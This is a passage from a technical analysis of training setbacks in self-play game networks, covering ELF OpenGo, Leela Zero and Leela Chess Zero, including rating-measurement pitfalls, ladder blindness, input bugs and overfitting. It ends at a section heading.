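Tian and colleagues first rated the network by playing each checkpoint against the one before it and adding up the Elo differences, a method that can inflate ratings. This curve rose almost steadily. They then played a full tournament among checkpoints taken every 50,000 steps and rated each one against the Nash mixture of them all:

$$r_i=\sum_j p_j\log\frac{w_{ij}}{1-w_{ij}}$$

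Here $w_{ij}$ is checkpoint $i$'s win rate against checkpoint $j$, and $p_j$ is $j$'s share of the mixture. Checkpoints in the mixture have a rating of zero, and weaker ones have negative ratings. This curve showed a decline between steps 300,000 and 400,000 that the first curve did not show.

Both can be right. Suppose, for example, that the mixture contains only one late checkpoint, F, and that A, B and C are successive checkpoints from earlier in training.

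| Checkpoint | Score against predecessor | Elo from consecutive pairs | Score against F | Nash-based rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0 | 5% | −2.9 |
| B | 55% | +35 | 3% | −3.5 |
| C | 55% | +70 | 2% | −3.9 |

B and C each beat their predecessor, so the Elo curve rises. But they do worse and worse against F, so the Nash-based rating falls. If a single number per player explained every result, a player that beat its predecessor would also do better against F. Unless the decline was a chance result, the network was learning things that worked against its recent self but not against the best checkpoints.

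That isn't yet a strategy cycle, because a cycle would require A to beat C, and in the example C might still beat A. Tian and colleagues don't report how the checkpoint from step 300,000 did against the one from step 400,000. Anyone could find out, because Facebook AI Research (2019) released 1,500 intermediate networks along with the games.

The Elo curve also climbed higher when the team compared checkpoints every 25,000 steps instead of every 50,000. If a single rating per checkpoint fitted all the results, the spacing would make no difference, since the smaller rating differences would add up to the same total. Some of the gap between the curves may come from early in training, when a new checkpoint wins almost every game and the rating difference is hard to measure.

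### Swings against fixed opponents

The team also tested the network against the prototype and two of its earlier versions, one at the level of a strong amateur and the other at the level of a typical professional. The network matched the prototype after about a million steps and was winning 60% of games against it by the end. Despite this upward trend, its win rates against all three opponents varied considerably from one checkpoint to the next.

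Because each opponent stayed the same, a real drop in win rate means that the network got worse at beating that opponent. This is a regression, but it needn't be part of a cycle. A rock-paper-scissors player who switches from rock to paper does better against an opponent who favours rock and worse against one who favours scissors. A cycling Go network could likewise improve against one fixed opponent while getting worse against another. If it did worse against all three at once, a general loss of strength would be more likely. Tian and colleagues say that the overall trends were similar for the three opponents but don't discuss whether the dips coincided. Even if the dips coincided, a cycle might still be possible, because the three opponents came from the same training run and may have shared strengths and weaknesses.

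Some of the variation must be chance, and the paper doesn't give the number of games behind each point. In a 100-game match between equal players, the score has a standard error of five percentage points. In a chess example from Braun, three late checkpoints scored 51.5%, 52% and 44% in 100-game matches against Stockfish. In a second set of matches, with less search on both sides, they scored 31%, 31.5% and 33%, so the checkpoint that had been weakest now had the highest score. Chance matters less when one side wins nearly every game, so the swings against the weaker prototypes late in training are better evidence of real changes in ELF OpenGo.

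The team was surprised that the network's strength fluctuated just as much after they cut the learning rate. They released the network from step 1.29 million, which was about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype. That corresponds to a win rate of about 70%, compared with 60% for the network at the end of the run.

*Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, a set of slides by Tian, Zitnick and colleagues, calls the pattern "zig-zag" and lists it among the remaining mysteries. It suggests that training a population of agents might be more stable. AlphaGo Zero's 55% gate might also have helped, but the team compared training with and without the gate only on strength. A small network trained for 12 hours without the gate won 100–0 against one trained with it, mainly because the ungated system didn't have to keep pausing for match results.

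### How a ladder works

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In the example below, Black (●) chases a white stone (○) on a 7×7 board. Unnumbered stones are there at the start, and the numbers show the order of moves.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | | | | | | ●13 | ●15 |
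| **6** | | | | | ●9 | ○12 | ○14 |
| **5** | | | | ●5 | ○8 | ○10 | ●11 |
| **4** | | | ●1 | ○4 | ○6 | ●7 | |
| **3** | | ● | ○ | ○2 | ●3 | | |
| **2** | | | ● | ● | | | |
| **1** | | | | | | | |

Black's first move leaves the white stone with one empty neighbour, D3, so White extends there to avoid capture. The two white stones now have two empty neighbours, D4 and E3. Black takes E3, which forces White to D4, and the pattern repeats diagonally until White reaches the edge of the board. Black captures all eight white stones with move 15.

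Now suppose White already has a stone at F6. White's move 10 connects to it, and the group has three empty neighbours instead of two. Black can fill only one at a time, so White escapes. The failed chase also leaves Black with scattered stones that White can attack. Players call the stone at F6 a ladder breaker. On a full 19×19 board, the breaker can be in the opposite corner from where the ladder starts, and it can turn a winning move into a serious mistake.

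Most human players follow the zigzag in their heads and check whether anything is in the way. This is harder for a tree search because it must find a long line in which almost every alternative is wrong. Facebook AI Research explains that the whole sequence is unlikely even if each correct move is likely. A ladder across the full board takes about 60 moves, so a search with a 95% chance of choosing each one correctly would get all 60 right only about 5% of the time.

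The value head could help by predicting early who will win the chase, but it learns from the results of games in which the same search chose the moves. Early in training, many of those games would contain ladders that one side had misplayed.

### The test of 100 ladders

Tian and colleagues collected 100 games with ladders from a public server where Go programs, including the prototype, played each other. From each game, they took the position in which the ladder mattered most. They added rotations and mirror images of these positions to make a test set of 800, then measured how often checkpoints from the main run chose a wrong move.

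The paper presents the error rate as a curve and doesn't list the values. With a constant learning rate, the network generally made fewer mistakes as training went on. After each cut in the learning rate, it made more mistakes for a while and then recovered. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 rollouts per move usually helped, but even late checkpoints got some ladders wrong. In ordinary games, each doubling of rollouts added about 200 Elo points, so the fourfold increase made the player roughly 400 points stronger but still not reliable at ladders.

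The rise in mistakes after each cut shows that the network forgot some of what it had learned. This is easier to interpret than a lost match because the test positions never change and no opponent is involved. The rise happened while the network was generally getting stronger against the prototypes. In self-play, both sides have the same weakness, so neither is likely to exploit it consistently.

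Tian and colleagues don't explain why cutting the learning rate had this effect. They stopped and restarted the training system for each cut, so something else may have changed too. For instance, if a restart cleared the stored games, the network would have resumed training on a much smaller set, with fewer ladders in it.

The general fluctuation may have another cause. A network that can't distinguish a working ladder from a broken one can still learn a habit of starting ladders or avoiding them. In *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, a forum thread that MikeKyle started, one participant recalled that another Go program, Leela Zero, had gone back and forth between the two habits. He suspected that its preference depended on whether recent training games contained more ladder wins or losses. This is an informal recollection, but it suggests how ladder play could swing without any change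 in the network's ability to distinguish working ladders from broken ones.

According to the team's slides, ELF OpenGo remained strong without solving ladders because it played other moves to avoid them. This works well in self-play, but it also means fewer ladders appear in the training data.

The second network did improve on the prototype in at least one case. In *Elf OpenGo paper released*, another forum thread, a player tested both on a ladder from a professional game. The prototype tried to run from the ladder even though it couldn't escape, while the new network usually didn't try.

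### Do convolutional networks memorise ladders?

ELF OpenGo's network is convolutional, so each layer updates every point on the board using only the points right next to it. Tian and colleagues suspect that such networks are poorly suited to ladders and "resort to memorizing specific situations". Facebook's blog post adds that the network probably has to learn each extra length of ladder separately. The paper doesn't test this, for example by measuring errors on short and long ladders.

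The most direct evidence comes from Leela Zero, a volunteer-run re-creation of AlphaGo Zero with a similar network. In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du (2023) gave its 40-block network (a block is a pair of layers) 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether there was a ladder breaker. Without search, the policy head typically assigned a probability of about 40% to the move that continues the ladder when there was no breaker, and 3% when there was one.

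Du then copied parts of the network's internal activity from one position of a pair into the other. Copying only one of the network's 256 channels, in just the first five blocks, produced 80% of the effect of adding a breaker. A network that had only memorised whole positions probably would not have such a compact signal that works for breakers in different places.

But the network hadn't learned a general rule either. It used a separate mechanism for each of the four diagonal directions, and it was much less accurate on ladders that were shorter or longer than usual. Du thinks this is because players rarely play ladders out, so long ones are scarce in the training games. That partly supports Facebook's idea about length. Information can travel two points per block, so even ELF OpenGo's 20 blocks could carry it across the board, and distance itself wasn't the obstacle.

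xela, in *How LZ reads out ladders*, tested seven Leela Zero networks on a position where starting a ladder is a mistake because of a breaker. Each network had 2,000 rollouts. Higher numbers are later networks.

| Network | Blocks | Policy head's probability for the bad ladder | Rollouts spent on it | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 29% | 239 | Another move |
| 57 | 5 | 57% | 494 | Another move |
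| 91 | 6 | 54% | 494 | Another move |
| 116 | 10 | 47% | 1,852 | Bad ladder |
| 157 | 15 | 93% | 1,983 | Bad ladder |
| 173 | 20 | 82% | 1,943 | Bad ladder |
| 258 | 40 | 3% | 4 | Another move |

Networks 57 and 91 had to search the ladder almost to the end before rejecting it. Network 116 searched only part of the way, wrongly judged that White was winning and stopped. So three later, larger networks failed where earlier ones had succeeded, until network 258 got the answer right almost without searching. (Network 45 also rejected a ladder that worked, so its correct answer here means little.)

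The test used only one position, and the later networks had both more blocks and more training, so it can't separate their effects. One reader suggested that network 258 might have learned only that a stone in the far corner is bad for the ladder. He proposed moving the stone one point at a time to see whether the network's output changed when the stone stopped breaking the ladder.

Another reader found that a slightly later Leela Zero network could still miss a ladder breaker. He started a working ladder for White, then added a distant black stone that broke it. White's next move should have dealt with the threat, but the network chose a move that left the ladder broken. Only three of its 1.3 million rollouts included Black escaping. KataGo, a newer open-source program, handled the same position in 252 rollouts. Du notes that many Go programs, including KataGo and the original AlphaGo, use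 separate code to work out ladders instead of relying entirely on the network.

Research on other network designs also suggests that convolution is part of the problem. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared two ten-block networks trained on human games. One was purely convolutional, and the other included Transformer blocks, which let each point on the board use information from every other point directly. They froze both networks and trained a small extra output on each one's internal activity to predict whether a ladder would succeed. The predictions were right 59% of the time for the convolutional network and 80% for the one with Transformer blocks, on a test set split evenly between successful and failed escapes.

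The network may have contained somewhat more information than the near-chance 59% implies, because the researchers counted uncertain answers as wrong. It was also half as deep as ELF OpenGo's network and was never trained by self-play. *From Images to Connections* (2023) found a similar weakness in Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board. Convolutional networks made many more mistakes on long-range patterns than networks that treat the board as a graph of connected points.

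*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* found that a Transformer network for chess represents future moves internally and relies on them in some positions. ELF OpenGo's network has a different design and may not have been able to learn this, but the finding suggests that trouble with ladders is a limitation of particular designs and training data, not of neural networks in general.

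### Outdated statistics inside the network

Tian and colleagues also describe several faults unrelated to strategy. One involved batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale by adjusting for their average and spread. The network calculates these statistics from the current batch during training, but during play it uses stored running averages, which lag because the weights keep changing. For example, if each step moves the stored average 1% of the way towards its new value, it still has 37% of the distance to go 100 steps after a sudden change.

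The network therefore played worse than it could have with the same weights. To fix this, the team ran 50 batches through the network after every 1,000 training steps and stored the plain average of their statistics. They report noticeably better and more consistent performance but give no figures.

A fault like this is easy to overlook because training still works. The team also mistakenly gave the policy head's training signal only 1/362 of its proper weight, and the program still reached the level of a good amateur before progress nearly stopped. In the early version of the system that used AlphaGo Zero's gate, matches between networks could also give misleading results. If the server requested 1,000 games and counted the first 400 to finish, short games would be overrepresented. The team made sure its own evaluations avoided this bias.

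### Resignations that narrowed the data

To save time, a program in self-play resigns when its estimated chance of winning gets very low. Early in the main run, the value head overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned games that it might have won. The training window filled with White wins, which trained the value head to favour White even more.

This fault first appeared as a drop in the value head's error, which looked like an improvement. Suppose a White win counts as +1 and a Black win as −1. If each side wins half the games, a network that can't tell positions apart does best by always predicting 0, which gives an average squared error of 1. If White wins 90% of the games, the same network can reduce its error to 0.36 by always predicting 0.8.

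The system already adjusted its resignation threshold to keep mistaken resignations at about 5%, but according to Tian and colleagues' slides, the adjustment came too late. In the paper, they credit the recovery to a different safeguard, which drew training positions equally from games won by Black and by White. In the slides, they instead call a large training window "the key". They don't report testing the two separately.

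### Too few games for each training step

Tian and colleagues found that training suffered if the system played far fewer than 10 new games per training step, probably because the network overfitted. The main run averaged about 13 games per step, compared with 30 for AlphaZero and 7 for AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero's success suggests that the minimum depends on other settings too.

The team therefore didn't add more training machines, which would have used up the games faster. Abandoning AlphaGo Zero's gate also helped, because the game-playing machines no longer had to discard unfinished games whenever a new network arrived. They produced over five times as many games, and the number of games per training step rose by about half. To avoid overfitting at the start, the system didn't begin training until it had at least 10,000 games.

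### Instability at the lowest learning rate

After the main run, the team continued training to 2 million steps with the learning rate cut again, to 0.00001. The network hardly improved, and training became unstable.

The team suspects that the games had become too similar. With such small updates, or if the network had already learned about as much as it could, successive versions would be nearly identical. The window would then hold 500,000 games by almost the same player, and the network would start to overfit them. Tian and colleagues suggest that a larger window may be necessary at low learning rates, but they don't report trying one.

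## Leela Zero: setbacks in a volunteer-run Go project

In late 2017, the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero, a public attempt to repeat AlphaGo Zero's training on volunteers' home computers. It ran for just over two years and produced some of the strongest Go networks that anyone could download. Training stalled several times, and one promoted network clearly lost a match to a much older one. Nobody documented a complete strategy cycle. Most of the evidence comes from match results and comments that volunteers posted on two Go forums, so many of the explanations for these setbacks are users' guesses.

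### How the volunteers trained it

According to Leela Zero's introductory notes, volunteers working together would need "less than 1700 years" to get a good network. Each volunteer ran a small program that connected to the project's server. From January 2018, the server assigned the program either a self-play game or a game in a test match. Training used the latest 500,000 games.

Leela Zero's self-play games included random moves to add variety, which made some games look like the result of a bug. According to the Leela Zero FAQ, Black would occasionally pass at the start, and White would often pass too and win immediately, because White gets 7.5 points for moving second.

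A newly trained candidate replaced the current network only if it beat it in a match. According to the FAQ, promotion required 95% confidence in a 55% win rate, or about 35 Elo points, and the match ended as soon as the results were clear enough. Poor candidates could fail within a few dozen games, while the successful ones in spring 2018 needed more than 400. The server numbered each promoted network and added its winning margin to a running total, which the project's website showed as a rating curve.

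### The first stalls

On January 3, 2018, a forum user started the thread *Leela Zero Stuck* because no candidate network had been promoted since the new year. Another user soon reported a new network that was about 200 points stronger in self-play, and argued that one to three days without a promotion didn't count as being stuck. He also wrote that a bug had made progress extremely slow over the project's first 800,000 games, but didn't say what the bug was.

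The network had only five blocks, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 20 or 40. Pascutto was using it as a trial before training anything larger. Later in *Leela Zero Stuck*, a user reported that the project had moved to six blocks with twice as many channels, and that "great improvements" had followed a fix the day before, which he didn't describe either. The two changes came within days of each other, so the larger network or the fix could explain the improvement.

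### Ladder errors in small and large networks

The same thread includes a match game from the first days of 2018 in which one network placed a stone in the path of a ladder, apparently to break it, but the stone didn't work as a breaker. One strong player guessed that the networks had learned what ladder breakers look like without reading out whether they work. On January 9, he posted a game in which Leela Zero had trouble with a ladder against a human opponent.

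Some users thought that a five-block network couldn't carry information far enough across the board. Pascutto replied that information from opposite edges could meet in the middle, and that the network's final layers connected the whole board anyway. The user lightvector had trained a network on professional games to mark every stone that couldn't escape capture. It learned to solve long ladders, almost up to the distance its layers allowed. So a network of this general kind can learn ladders if it is trained directly to recognize them, but Leela Zero was trained only to choose good moves and predict the winner.

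Complaints about ladders continued with larger networks. In September 2018, one user wrote that people were exploiting a ladder weakness in a Leela Zero bot on a Go server, and another said that ladders still sometimes ruined games for 40-block networks. These comments don't show whether the errors had gone away and returned. The best evidence for a return is xela's test of a single position, in which networks 57 and 91 rejected a bad ladder and the later networks 116, 157 and 173 chose it.

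### Adding ELF's games

On May 2, 2018, Facebook released the ELF OpenGo prototype and announced that it had beaten Leela Zero 200–0. The next day, Facebook (2018) corrected the score to 198–2. It had replayed the match with 50 seconds a move for both sides because a flaw in the setup had given Leela Zero less time than intended.

Volunteers then converted ELF's network to run in Leela Zero's software. The project cancelled the first test match because the conversion was faulty and the converted network was losing badly, according to users in *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights*. A working version soon won 93% of its games against Leela Zero's network 132.

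The project began adding ELF's self-play games to its training data. Leela Zero therefore learned to imitate ELF's search as well as its own, and trained on positions that its own games might rarely have reached. According to a user in the *Leela Zero progress thread*, Pascutto limited ELF's games to half the training window, or 250,000 games.

Promotions became more frequent. *LZ's progression* (2018), another forum thread, lists four between April 22 and May 2, and six between May 4 and May 9. But the project had also changed the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks moves in self-play, so ELF's games may not fully explain the increase.

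Retests against ELF, whose network stayed the same, showed slower progress.

| Leela Zero network | Date of result (2018) | ELF's win rate | ELF's lead in Elo (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | Early May | 93% | 450 |
| 136 | May 10 | 94.2% | 485 |
| About 142 | About May 20 | 89.6% | 375 |
| About 147 | June 3 | 86.2% | 320 |

Between networks 132 and 136, Leela Zero's self-play rating rose by 150 points, but ELF's lead over it didn't shrink. Official test matches ran to about 400 games, so chance could easily explain ELF's slightly better second score, but probably not the whole gap between the self-play gain and the results against ELF. One user, who had no games to test the idea, suggested that Leela Zero had started to play more like ELF, and that a weaker player wins less often against a stronger one with the same style.

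Between the last two tests, Leela Zero's self-play rating rose by about 195 points while ELF's lead over it fell by 56, so Leela Zero was improving, but much more slowly than its rating was rising. One user called the project "moribund" on this evidence, while another welcomed the extra wins against the strongest opponent available.

The critic also claimed that Leela Zero had regressed to about the level of network 139, citing "third party testing" but giving no scores. When about 88,000 games passed without a promotion, others in the thread replied that earlier promotions had taken longer. After another gap of several days, the critic predicted network 148 would be the last. He thought the 15-block network had reached its limit and ELF's games would soon run out. The 15-block series continued to network 157.

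Partial scores from the ELF matches were skewed toward short games, as in ELF OpenGo's own early test matches. A user in *LZ's progression* explained that ELF sometimes misplayed a ladder and resigned early, so Leela Zero looked better after 50 games than after 400.

### Did Leela Zero inherit ELF's habits?

The few specific comparisons that users made suggest that Leela Zero kept some of its own preferences, even though ELF's games made up half of the training window. A user noted in *Elf OpenGo paper released* that ELF's prototype was unusual in rating Black as the favourite on an empty board. It also estimated that a knight's-move reply in one common opening lowered White's chance of winning by about seven percentage points. Yet in a thread about Leela Zero's progress, the same user wrote that network 157 tended to play the knight's move in that opening, although it came from a series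 that had trained on ELF's games.

*Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* notes that both Leela Zero and ELF had trouble with ladders, so ladder mistakes are a poor test of whether Leela Zero inherited weaknesses from ELF. Leela Zero was already making these mistakes in January, so ELF's games can't have introduced the problem, though they may have reinforced it. A proper test would train two copies of one network, one with ELF's games and one without, and compare their moves. None of the forum discussions reports such a test.

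The project later used the same approach with a larger network of its own. According to the *Leela Zero progress thread*, moving from 15 to 20 blocks had not made the project's networks stronger right away. Meanwhile, a 40-block network trained on Leela Zero's and ELF's games had become about as strong as ELF's second network. The 40-block network was too slow to take over immediately, so the project planned to add its games to the training data for the 20-block series. Any habits it had learned from ELF could therefore have reached later networks indirectly.

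### The rating curve and outside opponents

In May 2018, a user called Vargo checked the project's ratings by playing a recent network against an older one. Between April 22 and May 14, eleven networks in a row had won promotion, each scoring about 54% to 59% against the one before. Multiplying the odds from these matches predicted that the last network, 90560, would win about 93% of its games against e860, the network that had been current at the start. In Vargo's 100 games, 90560 won 78 and lost 22.

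The promotion matches implied a gain of about 455 Elo points, while the direct match implied about 220. Chance in the direct match can't explain the resulting gap of 15 percentage points in win rate, because the standard error is only about four points, although Vargo suspected that 100 games were too few. Luck in the promotion matches is a better explanation, since the project tested many candidates and kept only the winners, whose scores were more likely to include some good luck. One user imagined a bug that made every network play at random. Some candidates would still win promotion by luck, and the Elo curve would keep rising.

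Another user suggested that a strategy cycle could also keep the curve rising, for example if one network won through ladders, the next through capturing fights and the third through general judgement. He did not claim to have seen this happen, and 90560's clear win over e860 is evidence against a complete loop in those eleven promotions.

In *Home-made Elo ratings for some engines* (2018), xela rated seven Leela Zero networks in a pool that also included ELF and older Go programs. All programs had the same time per game, and GNU Go, a conventional program, had a fixed rating of 1,500. These are the ratings from September 25:

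| Network | One-minute games | Five-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 2,483 | 2,600 |
| 91 | 2,804 | 3,272 |
| 116 | 3,186 | 3,854 |
| 141 | 3,294 | 4,309 |
| 157 | 3,550 | 4,463 |
| 173 | 3,350 | 4,328 |
| 174 | 3,490 | 4,279 |
| ELF prototype | 3,594 | 4,556 |

Most of these ratings have margins of error of about 100 to 200 points, but the steady rise from network 57 to 141 is too large to be chance. It also wouldn't have happened if the networks had only been cycling through strategies.

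Networks 141 and 157 are the best pair for checking the official rating curve because they were the same size, so equal time allowed about the same amount of search. The 16 promotions between them, at the usual 35 points or so each, would have raised the official rating by about 560 points. In xela's tests, the gain was 256 points in one-minute games and 154 in five-minute games.

### Network 157 and its larger successors

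xela's ratings stop rising after network 157. In about September 2018, Vargo played that network, which had 15 blocks, against the 40-block network 176, with five minutes per side per game. The older network won 29–11, as he reported in *LZ's progression*. Two equally strong players would produce a score this one-sided only about once in 150 such matches.

This is the clearest case of a promoted Leela Zero network losing to a much older one, but it doesn't show that the newer network had forgotten anything. Larger networks take longer to evaluate each position. On the same hardware, network 157 could examine about 1,510 positions a second, compared with 520 for a later 40-block network. The project's tests didn't give both sides equal time, so slower networks weren't at a disadvantage. On the project's server, an unofficial 40-block network beat network 157 by 337 games to 63. Someone running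 Leela Zero at home might still have been better off with the older network.

The dispute continued in November, when hydrogenpi7 claimed in *so basically leela zero has made 0 progress in the last 4mo* that network 157 still beat the latest 40-block network when given equal time. He gave no scores. Other users had already reported wins for networks 181 and 185, and they ran new matches against network 191.

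| Later network | Score against network 157 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 176 | 11–29 | Five minutes per side |
| 191 | 8–2 | Fifteen minutes per side, two graphics cards |
| 191 | 33–29 | Equal time, games started from set openings |
| 200 | 17–3 | Five minutes per side |

The user bernds had run a match similar to the 8–2 one and noticed that his games were all identical for about 40 moves. A large win might therefore mean only that network 157 misjudged one opening. He then started the networks from different eight-move openings, each played with both colours, and the newer network's lead almost disappeared. Vargo replied that his own ten games had all been different, but ten games are too few to settle the matter.

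The 17–3 result, which Vargo posted in *LZ's progression*, suggests that network 200 had overtaken network 157 even with equal time. The gains also showed against ELF's second network, which beat network 160 by 18–2, network 204 by 138–62 and network 213 by only 19–18. The conditions varied and some matches were short, but together the results suggest that the 40-block networks had needed more training before their better judgement made up for their slower search.

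### How the project ended

By December 2019, volunteers had played 500,000 games without a new network earning promotion. The training window therefore held only games by one network. Sigaty (2019), in *End of Leela Zero Development January 31 2020?*, quotes Pascutto's announcement that he had enlarged the window to 750,000 games and cut the learning rate one last time, to 0.00001. If these changes didn't work, he wrote, the training run had "pretty much reached the end".

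ELF OpenGo's developers had also suggested a larger window for low learning rates, though the two projects' rates aren't directly comparable because Leela Zero trained on much smaller batches (96 positions). Five days after Sigaty's post, another user reported three newly promoted networks. Pascutto had changed both settings at once, so the promotions don't show which change helped.

Pascutto no longer had the time or energy to start a second run. He planned to keep the server going until January 31, 2020, and possibly longer if the network began improving again. He suggested that volunteers could build a Leela Zero 2.0 or join another project, such as SAI or KataGo.

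## Leela Chess Zero's rating fall of spring 2018

Leela Chess Zero applied Leela Zero's method to chess, also using games supplied by volunteers. In early May 2018, a little over two months into the project, its official rating began to swing around network 253 and then fell. Over the next week or so, the developers repaired two faulty inputs and changed several settings. They concluded that the main cause was overfitting from using each position about 14 times in training. They had good reasons, but the changes overlapped, which makes their effects hard to separate, and some outside testers found no recovery in real strength.

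Before the fall, the program was improving quickly, though unevenly. *Leela Chess Zero*, an article from late April, reports that a conventional engine solved 94 of 100 test problems and Leela Chess Zero solved 41, but Leela Chess Zero won the first ten games of a match between them. In *LCZero progress*, majortom (2018) played network 239 against network 173, which was ten days older. He gave network 239 less search to compensate for its being larger and slower, and it still scored 63% over 200 games.

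### Promotion without a gate

In late March, Leela Chess Zero began to relax Leela Zero's promotion rule by promoting networks that lost their match by up to 50 Elo points. A volunteer pointed out in *Promoting up to -50 ELO matches now* (2018) that small losses add up. The project had rejected one network for losing 56 points but accepted three that lost 46, 28 and 18, or 92 in total.

By May, the project accepted every new network, according to a user in the forum thread *LCZero* (2018). It used matches against the previous network only to draw the rating chart. A decline therefore showed on the chart, whereas in Leela Zero it would have appeared as a stall. Like AlphaZero, the project also had no test to keep a weaker network from producing training games.

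### The order of events

Leela Chess Zero's developers recorded their investigation in *Large Elo fluctuations starting from ID253* (2018), a wiki page they updated during May. The page gives few dates, so those marked "about" below are estimates based on a pace of six networks a day and on which networks forum users were testing on known days.

| Date (2018) | Network | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | – | A code change disconnects two inputs during play |
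| About May 2 | 227 | The project moves from 10 blocks to 15 |
| May 3 | About 234 | Version 0.8 of the program changes two search settings |
| About May 5 | 243–245 | Networks stop taking a free queen in one test position |
| About May 6 | 253 | Large swings begin on the official rating chart |
| May 8 | About 261 | Developers try resetting training to an earlier checkpoint |
| About May 11 | 271 | Version 0.10 reconnects the inputs; the rating rises for one network, then falls |
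| About May 12 | Between 271 and 287 | Developers cut the learning rate; the rating rises for a few networks, then falls |
| About May 13 | 287 | Developers cut the weight of the value loss to 0.25; the rating rises |
| May 19 | – | Developers decide against a rollback |

The trouble probably started before network 253. Several users considered networks 231 to 236 the strongest, and others thought 237 was the last healthy one. In *Lczero stalled in progress?*, Flesher (2018) asked why the program had stopped improving. Another user, Albert Silver, replied with the clearest sign of trouble, a position in which White could take Black's queen. Network 242 gave the capture a probability of 91.7%, but the next three networks gave it 17.8%, 14.4% and 0.8%.

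A single position isn't enough to judge a network's overall strength, but failing to take a free queen looks more like a fault than a new strategy. The program did take the queen when given the position without the preceding moves, so the fault was related to how the network used the game's history.

### Two inputs missing in play

A chess network receives the board as a stack of 8×8 grids, called planes. Most of them show where each type of piece stands, now and a few moves earlier. One plane contains only ones, which helps the network locate the edge of the board. Another holds the number of moves by either side since the last capture or pawn move. A player can claim a draw when this number reaches 100, or 50 moves by each side.

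Until April 2018, the program gave the network earlier positions from the wrong player's point of view. The developer crem recalled in *A0 subtlety* (2019) that the network "somehow still worked". The fix introduced a new bug that stopped the program from filling the counter and the plane of ones during play, although both were still filled in training.

A mismatch like this can do more harm than an input that is always missing. In simplified form, a unit in the network's first layer adds up

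$$s=w_1\cdot 1+w_{50}\cdot n+(\text{the other inputs})$$

where $n$ is the counter and $w_1$ and $w_{50}$ are learned weights. In training, the network learned weights that worked with all the terms present. In play, the first two terms were zero. With $w_{50}=0.01$ and $n=60$, for example, the sum would be 0.6 too low from the counter alone. The counter ran from 0 to 99 while every other input was 0 or 1, so even a small weight could have a large effect.

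Still, the timing counts against this fault as the cause of the fall. The fault had been in the program for almost a month, and the rating had risen for most of that time. When the developers released the fix in version 0.10, they wrote in the leela-chess *Releases* notes that they didn't expect it to end the fluctuations.

The queen position is also evidence against the counter as the explanation. Black's last move there was a capture, so the counter was zero with or without the fault. The missing plane of ones can't explain why the history mattered either, since it was missing in both cases.

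The developers later found another fault in the same input. According to Leela Chess Zero's blog, the counter had been in the wrong place in the training data, so networks had trained without it. If that was already true in the spring, restoring the counter in play could hardly have helped.

### Search settings and the learning rate

Version 0.8 came out on May 3, the day the problems started according to one user in Flesher's thread. It contained about 100 code changes, so the timing alone was not enough to identify a cause.

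The main suspects were two search settings. In programs of this kind, each rollout chooses the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the move's average result so far, $P(a)$ is the policy head's probability for it, $n(a)$ is the number of rollouts that have tried it and $N$ is the total for all moves. The setting $c$, known as PUCT or Cpuct, controls how readily the search tries moves it has rarely tried before. Version 0.8 lowered $c$ from 0.85 to 0.6. The search therefore needs about twice as many rollouts to give an untried move the same bonus as before, because that bonus is proportional to $c\sqrt{N}$ and $(0.85/0.6)^2 \approx 2$.

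An untried move has no average result, so the program assumes one, called first play urgency (FPU). Version 0.8 corrected an error in FPU and introduced a reduction of 0.1, which lowered the assumed value of untried moves. Both changes pushed the search towards moves it already favoured. If the policy head gave a strong tactical move a low probability, the search was less likely to find it, and the network was less likely to learn it from the training games.

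The contributor jkiliani defended the PUCT change in *LCZero*. It had made the program considerably stronger in self-play tests across several networks, but he accepted that it might make some tactics harder to find. A self-play test could miss this weakness because both sides would share it.

Version 0.8 also let the program resign training games, and it fixed an error that had ended official matches in draws after 50 moves by both sides combined instead of 50 each. The project's way of measuring strength therefore changed at about the same time as its networks. Version 0.9 then repaired the resignation code and a cache of earlier network outputs, which could return a result for the right position with the wrong history. The decline continued after these repairs, although the cache error might seem to explain the queen blunder.

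The learning rate was another suspected cause. The developers lowered its two settings, one from 0.001 to 0.0005 and the other from 0.0005 to 0.0001. Smaller updates would slow overfitting, but the network would still train on the same positions repeatedly.

### Fourteen uses of each position

The developers worked out how often training reused a position. Volunteers played about 160,000 games a day, with an average of 135 positions each:

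$$160{,}000\times135=21.6\text{ million new positions a day}$$

The project trained about six networks a day. Each took 50,000 steps on batches of 1,024 positions, or 51.2 million positions:

$$6\times51.2\text{ million}=307.2\text{ million positions a day}$$

Dividing the second figure by the first gives an average of 14.2 uses per position. The developers thought the right number was one or slightly less, and Braun's later chess project allowed four. Leela Chess Zero had about one new game for every two training steps, while ELF OpenGo had 13 games per step, with batches twice as large.

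Reuse is especially risky for the value head because all the positions in a game share one result, whereas the policy head has a separate target for each position. At this rate, training used each game's result about 1,900 times. A network could learn to recognise a game from details of the position and recall who won, without learning to judge similar positions it hadn't seen.

DeepMind had encountered this problem before. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), its paper on AlphaGo Zero, reports that a combined policy and value network and a low weight on the value component made it possible to avoid overfitting to game results. Leela Chess Zero's developers also tried a low weight, setting it to 0.25 for the value loss, the $(z-v)^2$ term in AlphaZero's training formula. An error in predicting the result then changed the network only a quarter as much as at full weight.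 The developers called this a temporary workaround because training still used each position about 14 times.

The calculation does not explain why the rating fell in May and not earlier, since the project had also trained six or seven networks a day in late April. One possible cause is the move to 15 blocks just before the fall. A larger network can memorise more, and it also plays more slowly. On majortom's computer, the smaller networks searched about 2.8 times as many positions a second. If the volunteers' computers showed the same difference, they could have played about 450,000 games a day with the smaller network, and each position would have been used only about five times in training. Another forum user thought the networks had been overfitting all along, and that the new resignations and changes to the learning rate had only exposed it.

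### Choosing between the suspects

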